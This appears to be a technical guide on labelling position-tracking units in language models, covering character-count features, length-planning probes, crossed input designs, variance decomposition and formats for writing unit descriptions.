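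Together these tests are strong evidence that Haiku uses the count to place newlines. Wording is an especially unlikely explanation for the patching result, because the words were identical throughout. But both tests act on the whole subspace, so they support a causal claim about the family of ten features and don't measure how much each feature contributes.

In Gemma 3 4B, the count's clearest curves and strongest causal effects appear in different layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the count forms a smooth spiral only at around layers 18 to 22, and that ablating neurons with peaked curves there reduces newline accuracy slightly. The count subspace has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, where the curve is much less distinct. A labeller therefore shouldn't assume that the units with the clearest curves matter most to the model's output.

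### The same count in open models

In February 2026, T-Tech repeated much of the line-breaking study on open models. Its researchers selected 1,000 web documents that contained no newlines and filled at least ten lines when wrapped at 150 characters. Models differ in how they encode line breaks, so the researchers counted any token containing a newline as a newline token.

GPT-2 models correctly predicted 12% to 20% of the breaks, depending on size, compared with 71% to 78% for Gemma 2 models. Size was not the main reason for this difference, since Pythia 410M reached 64% and GPT-2 XL, which is several times larger, reached only 20%. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters more, particularly how much formatted text it contains.

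The researchers then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Best layer | $R^2$ of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 |

Probe accuracy is only a rough guide to what a model does with the count. The two Pythia models have almost the same $R^2$, yet the smaller one predicted only 36% of the newlines. Gemma 3 4B has a low $R^2$, although every Gemma 3 model tested predicted at least 64% of them, possibly because a linear probe fits a straight direction and does poorly if the curve bends too sharply.

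To find individual features in three of the models, T-Tech took an SAE from each model's best layer, averaged each feature's activation at every count and ranked the features by the variance of those averages. Feature 126269 in Llama 3.1 8B, with a peak near 62 characters, ranked fourth in its model, and feature 44341 in Gemma 2 9B, with a peak near 69, ranked fifth. The method suits hills, for the reasons above, but this variance depends on a feature's scale. Doubling all of a feature's activations quadruples the variance and moves the feature up the list, though it follows the count no more closely. Dividing by the feature's total variance, as in the $R^2$ measure for absolute position, removes this bias.

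Haiku's count is already accurate after layer 1, but none of the open models had its best layer among the first two. The count also takes up fewer dimensions in the open models than in Haiku. Three directions hold 94% to 98% of the variance in every open model except GPT-2, where they hold 79%. This analysis used different models and a single width, so it is hard to say whether the differences come from the models or the method.

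Wrapping every line at 150 characters also limits what can be concluded about the two named features. Feature 126269 might respond to 62 characters used or to about 88 remaining, and T-Tech's measurements fit both. "Characters since the last newline" is the more natural reading, given what the features in Haiku do, but a run at a second width would settle the question. T-Tech also did no ablation or patching, and describes its probe results as correlational.

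Shabalin and Piotrowski's work on Gemma 3 4B extends the method to neurons. For seven of the eight features with the cleanest peaks at layer 20, they found a single neuron with a similar tuning curve. Most of these pairs also had closely related weights, but one pair matched only in its curves. No neuron had weights related to those of the eighth feature, although 462 neurons had curves that correlated with its curve at above 0.7. Smooth curves with a single broad bump often resemble one another, so showing that two units play the same role requires matching weights as well as similar curves.

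Neurons in models like Gemma and Llama can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations. Averaging the two together could cancel much of the signal, so each neuron needs two tuning curves, one for each sign. For example, one layer-20 neuron matches one transcoder feature when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative.

### Separating length so far from planned length

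The causal mask hides later text, so a unit can count the length so far but can only predict the final length. If a unit's activation correlates with the final length of human-written documents, the likely cause is genre. An encyclopaedia article is usually longer than a product review, and the first sentence is enough to tell them apart. Text generated by the model is better test material, because the model's own predictions determine where it ends.

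*LARFT* separates the length so far from the final length by probing at two tokens. At the first generated token, the length so far is the same for every answer, so a probe that predicts the final length there must be using some kind of forecast. At the last token, the length so far equals the final length, so counting is enough. In the shallow layers, only the last-token probes succeeded. If single units behave like the probes, a unit in those layers that seems to represent length is probably counting rather than planning.

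An experimenter can separate all three quantities by asking the model for a fixed number of words. Suppose the model writes one sentence of 8 words and another of 12.

| Words requested | Current word | Length so far | Length remaining | Planned length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5th | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 12 | 5th | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 12 | 9th | 9 | 3 | 12 |

A unit that tracks length so far has equal activations in the first two rows, one that tracks length remaining has equal activations in the first and last rows, and one that tracks planned length has equal activations in the last two. The labeller would average over many sentences. The best comparisons use pairs where the model has written exactly the same words under both instructions, so that the recent wording can't explain a difference.

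### Experiments with length instructions

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) used such pairs in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to write a sentence of a given length ending in a given word, for example 10 words ending in "telescope". The model nearly always hit the target exactly for lengths below 11 words and became less accurate above that. They then patched the activations on the "-word" token from a prompt asking for a shorter sentence into a prompt asking for a longer one. Patching any layer from about 4 to 18 made the model much more likely to write the final word at the shorter length. After layer 18 the patch had almost no effect, which suggests that later tokens have collected the information by then.

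Three attention heads in layer 18 collect this information. One contributes most early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards, and the third right at the end. Their combined output grows smoothly as the sentence nears the target length. This resembles the boundary heads in Haiku. Inside the heads of both models, the vectors for the current position line up with the vectors for the target length when the position equals that length.

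When a prompt explicitly requests a length, a unit that only responds to the number "10" in the prompt would also seem to track planned length. Dunefsky and colleagues ruled this out for the heads with a further experiment in which the prompt never stated the length. They gave the model two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third would end. When they patched in activations from a prompt with shorter strings at the closing delimiters of the first two strings, the model predicted that the third would end at roughly the shorter length. A labeller could use the same prompts to test a candidate unit for planned length, since the length can only be inferred from the examples.

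In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested the 5,120 individual entries of an attention layer's output vector, which are closer to single units. They had Llama 2 13B summarise sentences under three kinds of prompt and tried to predict from each entry alone how many tokens the model had written. The best entry had an $R^2$ of 0.11 with no length instruction, 0.14 when the prompt stated how many tokens to delete, and 0.38 when it also gave the lengths of the source and the summary. A probe on all the entries together scored above 0.9 with every prompt. The figures for single entries may be too low, because this method predicts position from activation and so does badly on entries whose activation rises and then falls with position.

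They then multiplied the best entries by a constant while the model was writing. With the most detailed prompt, large positive factors made summaries shorter and negative factors made them longer. In one example, multiplying the top ten entries by −10 lengthened a summary from 7 words to 19. Multiplying entries that carried no length information had almost no effect. In models whose attention heads share keys and values, multiplying the best entries changed the length only if the researchers had fine-tuned the models on the task. "Length so far" is a safer label for these entries than "planned length", because they were chosen for predicting the number of tokens already written. If the model compares that number with a target, exaggerating it should make the model stop sooner, which fits the shorter summaries.

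The best evidence on remaining length without any instruction comes from Merzouk and colleagues, who trained one linear probe to predict the number of tokens left at every point in an answer. They compared it with a countdown that starts from the estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one per token. On school mathematics problems, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was off by 37 tokens on average and the countdown by 44. The probe's error was smaller by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the models' activations often contain a forecast that changes as the answer develops.

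Two of their other results show how easily a response to wording can be mistaken for an estimate of length. When Qwen3 4B wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider, the probe's estimate rose by 73 tokens on average, compared with a fall of about 1 at similar points elsewhere. The rise may reflect a real increase in planned length, but the researchers acknowledge that the probe may only have learned to add tokens whenever "Wait" appears. The prompt's length and vocabulary alone were also enough to recover about half of the probe's advantage at the end of the prompt. A unit that seems to carry planned length might therefore be responding to hard questions, or to words common in them.

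Llama wrote an average of 227 tokens without intervention. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream at layer 24 changed this average to 155 at one end of the range and 283 at the other. The researchers did not test random directions for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to length.

Only one of these experiments examined SAE features under length instructions. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compared the ten most active features with and without an instruction to answer in one, two or three sentences. Some features appeared among the top five only when the instruction was present, and the study suggests that they are central to controlling length. But the design can't separate length from wording, because the instruction also adds words to the prompt, and a feature for the word "sentence" or for small numbers would produce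 the same result. Without the instruction, the features were identical for all three lengths, but this is a weak control if the prompts were identical too.

None of these studies identifies a neuron or SAE feature that tracks planned length. The evidence for planned and remaining length comes from attention heads and linear probes, and there may be no single unit that cleanly represents either quantity. A labeller who finds a unit that seems to represent one should first check whether it tracks length so far instead, using answers of different lengths that begin with the same words.

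## Separating position from wording by changing the input

A tuning curve shows how a unit's activation varies with position, but in ordinary text the words vary with position too. Suppose every context starts at the top of a document and sentences average 20 tokens. A unit that responds only to the first word of a sentence is active at index 1 in every context, but at only about 5% of later indices. Its tuning curve is therefore about 20 times as high at index 1 as elsewhere, even though the unit does not track absolute position.

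In a corpus that mixes 60-token product reviews with long encyclopaedia articles, only the articles reach index 500, so a unit that responds to encyclopaedic prose seems to become more active later in the context. Plotting activation against position separately for each kind of text removes this trend, but it doesn't help separate the effect of position from that of wording that nearly always comes at the top of a file. To do that, the labeller has to put the same words at different positions, and different words at the same position.

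### A crossed design for the first-ten unit

Two wrong labels for the first-ten unit are "start of sentence" (the first word of a sentence) and "start of document" (the first ten tokens or so of a document). A two-by-two design compares the unit's activation on the same word at the start and in the middle of a sentence, at both early and late positions. A place name works well because it is capitalised both at the start of a sentence and in the middle. In the table, each word and each full stop is one token, and late positions have 200 tokens before the sentences shown.

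| Input | Index of "Lisbon" | "First ten tokens" | "Start of sentence" | "Start of document" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, sentence start: "It rained. Lisbon flooded." | 4 | Active | Active | Active |
| Early, mid-sentence: "The streets of Lisbon flooded." | 4 | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Late, sentence start: the same article, then "It rained. Lisbon flooded." | 204 | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
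| Late, mid-sentence: the same article, then "The streets of Lisbon flooded." | 204 | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Extra case: a different document, then a new one that opens "The streets of Lisbon flooded." | 204 | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The two-by-two design rules out "start of sentence", which makes the wrong prediction for two of the four inputs. It can't separate "first ten tokens" from "start of document", because both early inputs open a document and neither late input does. The extra case separates them by putting the opening of a document late in the context.

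Three numbers summarise the four main inputs. Let $a_{ES}$ be the mean activation for early sentence starts, $a_{LM}$ the mean for late mid-sentence positions, and so on:

$$\text{position} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{ES}+a_{EM}-a_{LS}-a_{LM})$$

$$\text{sentence start} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{ES}+a_{LS}-a_{EM}-a_{LM})$$

$$\text{interaction} = (a_{ES}-a_{EM})-(a_{LS}-a_{LM})$$

The first-ten unit has a position effect of 5, and its sentence-start effect and interaction are both zero. A unit that responds to sentence starts only early in the context would have a mean of 5 for early sentence starts and 0 in the other three conditions. Its position and sentence-start effects would both be 2.5, and its interaction would be 5.

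The measured token has to be identical in all the inputs. A common word often has four versions in GPT-2's vocabulary, depending on whether it has a capital letter and a space before it. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found neurons that respond to the same word but differ in which versions activate them. Putting a space before "Lisbon" in every input keeps the token the same and the word away from index 1, where the vectors are abnormal.

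The labeller should repeat the test with many names and many preceding passages. If activations within each cell have a standard deviation of 2, then 100 sentences per cell give a standard error of about 0.28 for the difference between two cells. The labeller can then find the cut-off by adding the preceding text one token at a time. Six extra tokens put "Lisbon" at index 10 and seven put it at index 11, where the first-ten unit should switch off.

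### What else each change affects

The same approach works on existing documents, such as the article that opens "The museum will reopen in March after repairs. Visitors must book online." But every edit that moves a token also changes something else.

| Change to the input | Result if "first ten tokens" is right | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Put neutral text in front | Active on the new text, inactive on the article | The topic, and the amount of earlier text |
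| Cut the document so that it begins mid-sentence | Active on the new first ten tokens | The opening becomes a fragment |
| Join a second document to the first | Inactive at the second opening | Attention can still draw on the first document |
| Shuffle the tokens | Active on whichever tokens come first | Grammar, predictability and sentence lengths |
| Remove the start-of-text marker | Active on one more word, if the marker counted as a token | Which tokens have massive activations |
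| Replace full stops with commas | No change | Sentence lengths, and whether capitals fit |
| Change the position indices directly | Depends on the model's position encoding | How well the model works |

No text is completely neutral, so it is best to use several kinds, such as a passage on another subject and a run of random words. There is some evidence that the wording at the very start has little effect on how a model represents later positions. Dong, Li and colleagues (*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, 2024) studied two versions of TinyLlama, one with rotary encoding and one with no positional encoding. They split each vector into its average at that position and a remainder that depends on the text. Removing the remainder from the first four tokens inside attention hardly changed the positional averages beyond token 256, which kept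 a cosine similarity to the originals above 0.99 in both versions. Removing the positional average instead reduced the similarity to 0.85 in the rotary version and −0.18 in the version with no positional encoding.

Moving text later can also affect SAE features unrelated to position. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that tokens at later positions are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are present there. If an SAE keeps only a fixed number of features per token, a feature for "Lisbon" could drop out late in the context because other features activate more strongly. A labeller can check for this by measuring the activation of a unit with a well-established lexical role on the same inputs. If that activation also falls, the edit is changing more than position.

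Joined documents need the separator that the model saw in training, or the model may not treat the start of the second document as a new beginning. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) found that models scored markedly better in their tests when a sentence was preceded by a special token, typically an end-of-sentence marker. They suggest that this is because training contexts often contain several sentences separated by such markers.

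Shuffling spreads the vocabulary of headlines and bylines over the whole context. A unit that responds to those words will then activate wherever they land, while the first-ten unit will still activate on the first ten positions. Shuffling only within sentences is better for testing sentence trackers because it leaves the full stops in place. Shuffled text is very unlike the training data, but positional signals can survive it. For example, traces of absolute position in Llama's attention persisted on random tokens.

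Replacing a punctuation mark is usually better than deleting it, because a deletion moves every later token one position earlier. The labeller should vary capital letters separately, since "late. we waited" and "late, We waited" distinguish a unit that responds to full stops from one that responds to capitals. The inserted-newline check on feature 8680 was a test of this kind.

Removing the start-of-text marker has different effects in different models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in a middle layer's activations lies along the first principal component. In Llama 3.1 8B this share was 97%, and it fell to 3% when they left the first position out of the calculation, so almost all of it came from the marker. When they ran the model without the marker, the share was 91% even with the first position left out, apparently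 because other tokens had developed massive activations instead. In Gemma 2 2B, running the model without the marker reduced the share from 77% to 9%. A first-token unit could therefore activate on several later tokens in Llama and stop activating in Gemma, for reasons largely unrelated to counting positions.

### Changing the indices without changing the text

In a model with learned absolute embeddings, an experimenter can leave the text alone and give its tokens different position embeddings. Sinha and colleagues call this a phase shift. The input for token $i$ becomes

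$$h_i = e(x_i) + p_{i+k}$$

so with $k = 100$, the first token gets the embedding for index 101. If the first-ten unit reads the position embedding, it should be inactive throughout the shifted text. If it depends instead on how many earlier tokens attention can reach, it should stay active on the same ten tokens, because the causal mask has not changed.

Models handle shifted text badly, so a change in activation might come from the model's general difficulty with the input. When Sinha and colleagues gave GPT-2 the same sentences at several shifts, it predicted more than 70% of them best with no shift. OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters also gave erratic results on question-answering and classification tasks, and the larger ones were affected more. Keeping the start marker at index 1 and shifting only the tokens after it reduced the problem in models that need such a marker.

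More drastic edits have the same problem. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* describes a wave in the average activation of SAE features across GPT-2's 1,024 positions, with about two full cycles in most layers. Zeroing or shuffling the position embeddings removed the wave, which suggests that the embeddings cause it. But both edits also increased the model's prediction error and the SAE's reconstruction error. Shuffling did less damage, so it is the better choice. Patching, as in the experiments on Haiku's line counts, changes the represented position more selectively.

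In a fully rotary model, a phase shift such as adding 100 to every index leaves the distances between tokens the same, so every activation also stays the same, apart from rounding, even if the unit is perfectly positional. This null result is therefore not evidence for a lexical label. Shifting every token except the start marker does have an effect, but only by changing the distance to the marker.

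For rotary models, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask instead. They measured $\Delta R^2$, the extra variance in attention scores that absolute position explains beyond distance alone, with and without the mask. The mask's share of the effect is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta R^2_{\text{no mask}}}{\Delta R^2_{\text{mask}}}$$

and they attribute the rest to the residual stream. Switching off the rotations and scrambling them gave nearly identical results in every model, which supports treating the two contributions as roughly separate. A labeller could make the same comparison with a unit's tuning curve. However, these models never ran without a mask in training, so a curve that disappears is weaker evidence than one that survives. Prepending and cutting text are safer in rotary models because they leave the model's own machinery intact.

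### Splitting the variance

Many units respond partly to position and partly to wording, and variance decomposition measures how much each contributes. Let $a_{w,t}$ be a unit's mean activation on word $w$ at position $t$. It splits into

$$a_{w,t} = \mu + \alpha_t + \beta_w + \gamma_{w,t}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_t$ is how far the mean at position $t$ lies above or below it, and $\beta_w$ is the same for word $w$. The interaction $\gamma_{w,t}$ is whatever remains. If every word occurs equally often at every position, the variances add up:

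$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + \mathrm{Var}(\beta) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)$$

Dividing each term by the total gives its share. The table shows the activations of four invented units on three words, early and late in the context.

| Unit | "Lisbon" (early / late) | "river" (early / late) | "slowly" (early / late) | Position | Word | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-ten unit | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
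| "Lisbon" anywhere | 6 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mostly position | 9 / 1 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 2 | 87% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| "Lisbon", only early | 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

For the unit that responds mostly to position, the overall mean is 4, the early mean is 7 and the late mean is 1. The position terms are therefore +3 and −3, with a variance of 9 out of a total of about 10.3. The word means are 5, 3 and 4, so the word terms are +1, −1 and 0, with a variance of about 0.67. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.67.

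Words and positions aren't balanced in ordinary text. "Once" opens many stories and is rarer elsewhere, so position and wording can both explain the same activations, and the share of variance attributed to each depends on which one the labeller fits first. A crossed design, which places every word at every position, avoids this. Each combination of word and position also needs several different surrounding texts. With only one, the effect of that text ends up in the interaction term and makes the unit look more mixed than it is.

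The split comes from work on whole hidden vectors. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, wrote the vector for position $t$ of text $c$, at a given layer, as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over all texts at position $t$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions in text $c$, each minus the overall mean. The context term therefore captures properties of a whole text, such as its topic or language. The effect of a single word like "Lisbon" goes mostly into the residual, along with any interaction between position and context. For labelling, an average for each word is often more useful. *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend (2021)* had already split hidden states into an average for each time step, an average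 for each input word and a remainder.

Dong, Li and colleagues later used their simpler split on models with rotary encoding, no encoding, and ALiBi, which penalises attention to distant tokens. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct positional vectors, but by the seventh layer all positions did. A unit that tracks late positions in such a model is therefore more likely to appear in a higher layer than in the first.

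The split is easy to apply to an SAE feature before its activation function, where the feature's value is $w_{enc} \cdot h + b_{enc}$ and its positional part is $w_{enc} \cdot \mathrm{pos}_t$. Neurons are harder because layer normalisation first rescales the vector by an amount that depends on position and wording together. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) handles this problem in GPT-2's first attention layer with an approximation that keeps the two separate. The approximation typically moved only about 5% of the attention weight to different tokens, so the mixing is small in that layer, but this is only weak evidence about later layers.

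### Units that respond to a word only at some positions

In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) ran every token at every position through an SAE and found that mixed units are rare at the input to GPT-2. They don't expect this to hold in later layers, where attention has mixed positional and token information.

The position share alone can mislead a labeller about such a unit. The unit for early occurrences of "Lisbon" needs both the right word and the right position, yet position explains only 20% of its variance. If the test used 1,000 words instead of three, the position share would fall to 0.05%, and the word and the interaction would each account for about half. An explainer that saw the early excerpts would write "Lisbon", and a labeller who checked only the position share would agree, even though the large interaction indicates that this label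 is incomplete.

To compare candidate labels directly, a labeller can use the variance measure from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues. Each label divides the tokens into those it covers ($y=1$) and those it does not ($y=0$), and its score is the fraction of variance that this division removes:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(a \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(a \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(a)}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the share of tokens that the label covers. For the invented unit, "early in the context" scores 0.2, "Lisbon" scores 0.4, and "Lisbon early in the context" scores 1. A label for a mixed unit should therefore state both conditions.

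The interaction also distinguishes a unit that needs both conditions from one that responds to either. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on every early token, plus 6 on "Lisbon" wherever it occurs. Its activation on "Lisbon" is 11 early and 6 late, and on other words it is 5 early and 0 late. The difference between early and late is 5 in both cases, so the interaction is zero. The unit responds to position and word independently, and a label that required both would miss most of its activations.

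Some interactions come only from the activation function. Suppose an early position adds 6 to a unit's input, "Lisbon" adds 6, and the bias subtracts 6. The input is 6 when both are present, 0 when only one is, and −6 when neither is. The activation function sets negative values to zero, so the unit is active only on early occurrences of "Lisbon", exactly like the unit in the table. However, the interaction before the function was zero. This affects what the label should predict, because a word that added 12 would activate the unit at any position. Running the decomposition before and after the activation function reveals such cases.

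If the wording of the surrounding text also seems to matter, the labeller can keep the current token and its position fixed and change only the text before it. Gibson analysed first-layer neurons in GPT-2 this way, always using "the" as the current token and placing it halfway through the context. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Neither the token nor its position can explain this difference, since both were constant.

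### Removing position before labelling

If position so often misleads the explainer, removing it first and labelling only what remains might seem better. Position would then get its own description, perhaps one curve for a whole layer. One reason to favour this approach, from Chughtai and Lau, is that a list of labels for individual features, however accurate, loses the geometry of the position embeddings.

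One way to separate position from wording is to build models that represent them separately, though this doesn't help someone who has to label an existing model. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* describes encoders with separate streams for position and meaning. They beat ordinary encoders on most of the linguistic phenomena in one benchmark and matched them on three others, but the design has not yet been extended to generative models. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings (2025)* proposes a smaller change to rotary attention (RoPE). In ordinary RoPE, the content of two tokens affects the distance at which they match best, and the change removes this effect.

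The closest test on existing models is by Delisle and Tan, who removed the first principal component from the activations, trained SAEs on the rest and added the component back to the reconstruction. To check how far this component depends on position, they replaced its value on each token with either its overall mean or its mean at that position, and measured the model's prediction loss. For the labelling test, one language model labelled the 100 features whose removal did the most damage, and another used the labels to tell active examples from inactive ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

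| Model | Normal loss | Loss with overall mean | Loss with mean for the position | Label score, standard SAE | Label score, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 0.470 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 0.835 | 0.742 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 0.521 | 0.722 |

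In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, the mean for the position restores almost all of the model's performance, so nearly everything the model uses in this component is a function of position. Yet removing the component raised the label scores in GPT-2 and lowered them in Llama and Gemma. The scores rose most consistently in the Pythia models and Qwen, where the component is less purely positional. With the roles of the two language models swapped, the scores changed in the same directions, but GPT-2's gain fell from 0.26 to 0.05.

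The gains also don't show that the same features received better labels, because removing the component changed which features were in the top 100. The scores of randomly chosen features moved by only about 0.03 at most. In Llama, the standard SAE had 62 features active almost only on the start-of-text marker. These should be easy to label, because nothing comes before the marker in their excerpts. Their removal may explain the lower average, in which case the method discarded positional features that the explainer could already describe.

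This also left much of the position information in place. A linear regression on GPT-2's activations explained 99% of the variance in log position before Delisle and Tan removed the component and 83% afterwards. In Pythia 1.4B, the figure stayed at about 93%. Features that track position could therefore still form.

A labeller can apply the idea to one unit without retraining by subtracting the unit's tuning curve from its activations and showing the explainer the excerpts with the highest remaining activations. This suits a unit with substantial word or interaction shares of the variance. For the first-ten unit it would be a mistake, because the subtraction would leave the explainer only the small contribution of the words to describe. The labeller should therefore run the decomposition first and skip the subtraction if position accounts for nearly all of the variance.

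The curve also has to be computed from contexts that start at random points in documents. Otherwise, subtracting it will remove part of the effect of wording. Even then, the curve covers only absolute position, so a feature that tracks position within a sentence, such as feature 4341, needs a separate curve over distance from the last full stop.

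## Writing a description of a positional role

A unit can pass every positional test and still have a poor label. The label "tracks position" is true of the first-ten unit, but a reader couldn't use it to predict which tokens the unit activates on.

### What the description has to include

A good description lets a reader sketch the unit's activations on an unfamiliar text. For a positional unit, the reader needs the quantity it tracks (in tokens or characters), the boundary where the count starts, the range over which the unit is active and the shape of its response. The description should also give the data and context length it is based on, and any known exceptions. The table gives these details for the first-ten unit, using invented test data, and for feature 126269 of Llama 3.1 8B, using T-Tech's measurements.

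| | First-ten unit | Feature 126269 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Token index | Number of characters |
| Boundary | Start of the context; the start-of-text marker is token 1 | Last newline |
| Range | 1 to 10 | Peak near 62, in measurements from 0 to 149 |
| Shape | Flat at about 5, then zero | Rises, then falls |
| Data | 1,024-token contexts from Wikipedia, code and news, starting at random points in documents | 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters |
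| Exceptions and open questions | None found; the count does not restart at a new sentence or document | May track the 88 or so characters remaining instead; unknown in ordinary prose |

People tend to leave out the boundary from which positions are counted, although it can change the predictions more than anything else. In a 1,024-token context with 20-token sentences, "the first ten tokens" covers 10 tokens if the count starts with the context and about 512 if it restarts at every sentence. The shape of the activation matters too, because "active on the first ten tokens" also fits a unit whose activation falls steadily from 5 to nearly nothing. Readers also need the context length to judge how far to trust the description, since one based only on 128-token prompts could be badly wrong at token 900.

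The old label for the first-ten unit was "start of sentence". A better one is "the first ten tokens of the context, whatever the words; activation about 5, then zero". This label is short enough for a search page, and the rest of the table can go in a longer, separate record.

### Sentences, templates, curves and rules

A sentence is the easiest form to read and search, and existing pipelines can already store and score it. However, the same unit can get many different sentences. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), Boggust, Ren and colleagues had a model describe features of GPT-2 small five times each, from different random samples of excerpts. With two standard prompts for writing sentences, the descriptions were identical only 12.2% and 0% of the time. Sentences also tend to include extra detail. One feature was active on variants of "expected to", and its description added that the phrase often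 indicates anticipation. A participant in the paper's user study thought this was a condition for activation and wrongly concluded that the phrase would not activate the feature in a sentence about the phrase itself.

A fill-in template, like the table above, makes omissions easy to see because a missing boundary leaves an empty row. A program can also compare completed templates to find units with the same role. But a template can only record the kinds of information its designer anticipated. Haiku's break predictors depend on both the space remaining and the length of the next word, so a template with a field for only one quantity would force the labeller to leave the other out.

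A fitted tuning curve is more precise. For a unit that switches off at some position, three parameters are enough:

$$\hat{a}(p) = \frac{A}{1 + e^{(p-c)/w}}$$

Here $A$ is the activation before the switch, $c$ is the cut-off and $w$ is how gradual the switch is. The first-ten unit has $A = 5$, $c = 10.5$ and $w \approx 0.1$, so its predicted activation is 4.97 at token 10 and 0.03 at token 11. A unit like 126269 needs a different formula with a peak and a width. The fit also measures how much of the activation the curve leaves unexplained. But nobody can search for a curve, and a good fit doesn't show that the labeller chose the right quantity, such as characters used rather than characters remaining.

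An executable rule is a short program that takes the tokens and returns a predicted activation for each:

```python
def predict(tokens):
    return [5.0 if i < 10 else 0.0 for i in range(len(tokens))]
```

A computer can run a rule written as code on millions of tokens without a language model, which might miscount. Writing the rule also forces the labeller to settle details that a sentence leaves vague. Python numbers the first token 0, and the rule is off by one if the test data includes a start-of-text marker and the original data did not. A rule for sentence position has to specify what happens to the count after "Dr." and after a question mark. Rules work less well for units that also respond to a topic, because the program then needs a language model to recognise the topic. A rule also gives definite predictions at token 5,000 even if nobody has tested the unit past token 1,024.

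One description can also cover a family of units. For the ten character-counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it might be "ten features that together cover 1 to 150 characters since the last newline, each active on one overlapping stretch, with wider stretches later in the line". Each feature's own label then only has to give its peak and width. The shared description is more informative than ten separate labels because the model's estimate of the count depends on the relative activations of two or three neighbouring features. But someone has to find all the members first, and the shared description can hide differences between them, such as how they respond to line width.

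The template is probably the best form to store for most positional units, because a program can turn it into either a sentence or a rule. Turning a sentence into a rule requires guessing what the writer meant.

### Can Semantic Regexes express position?

Semantic regexes are the closest thing to a template that researchers have tested at scale. They extend regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, to cover meaning. An explainer builds a pattern from a small set of components instead of writing a sentence.

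| Component | Example | What it matches | Use for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | An exact string | Can name a visible boundary, such as a full stop |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of a word, such as "colors" | None |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | A category, such as "red" and "blue" | None |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:symbol color:])` | A pattern within a topic | None as defined |
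| Sequence | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | One pattern directly after another | Can express a short distance from a visible token |
| Alternation | "and" or "or" | Either of two patterns | None |
| Optional | `[:field color:]?` | A pattern or nothing | Can make a short distance flexible |

None of these components expresses position directly. A sequence can describe the word right after a full stop, and a long chain of optional "any word" fields could extend this to the first ten words of a sentence. It can't describe the first ten tokens of a context, because the start of a context is usually not a visible string. It also can't describe an activation that rises and falls. An explainer could write "first ten tokens" in the context component, which accepts any text, but the prompt defines context as a shared topic.

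Boggust and colleagues designed the language by examining thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding components until they stopped finding new patterns. They report that the language could describe every feature they examined. Any positional features among them probably looked like features for words or topics, since Neuronpedia's excerpts don't show where a token was in its context.

One possible addition is a position modifier, together with a component that matches any token. The first-ten unit would then be

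`@{:position token 1-10 from context start:}([:any:])`

and a unit that responds to "Lisbon" only near the start would be

`@{:position token 1-10 from context start:}([:symbol Lisbon:])`

The same modifier could count characters from the last newline. This would fit the plans of Boggust and colleagues, who expect to add components as researchers discover new feature behaviour. The description would still need a separate entry for the shape of the response, because a pattern either matches or doesn't.

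The explainer would also need better evidence. It receives ten excerpts of up to 32 tokens, each centred on its most active token, with strongly active tokens marked. For the first-ten unit, the marked run would sit at the left edge of every excerpt, so a good explainer might detect the pattern. For feature 126269, the newline would just fit in the excerpt, but the explainer would still have to count characters. For a unit that becomes active at token 200, the excerpts would contain no clue to its position.

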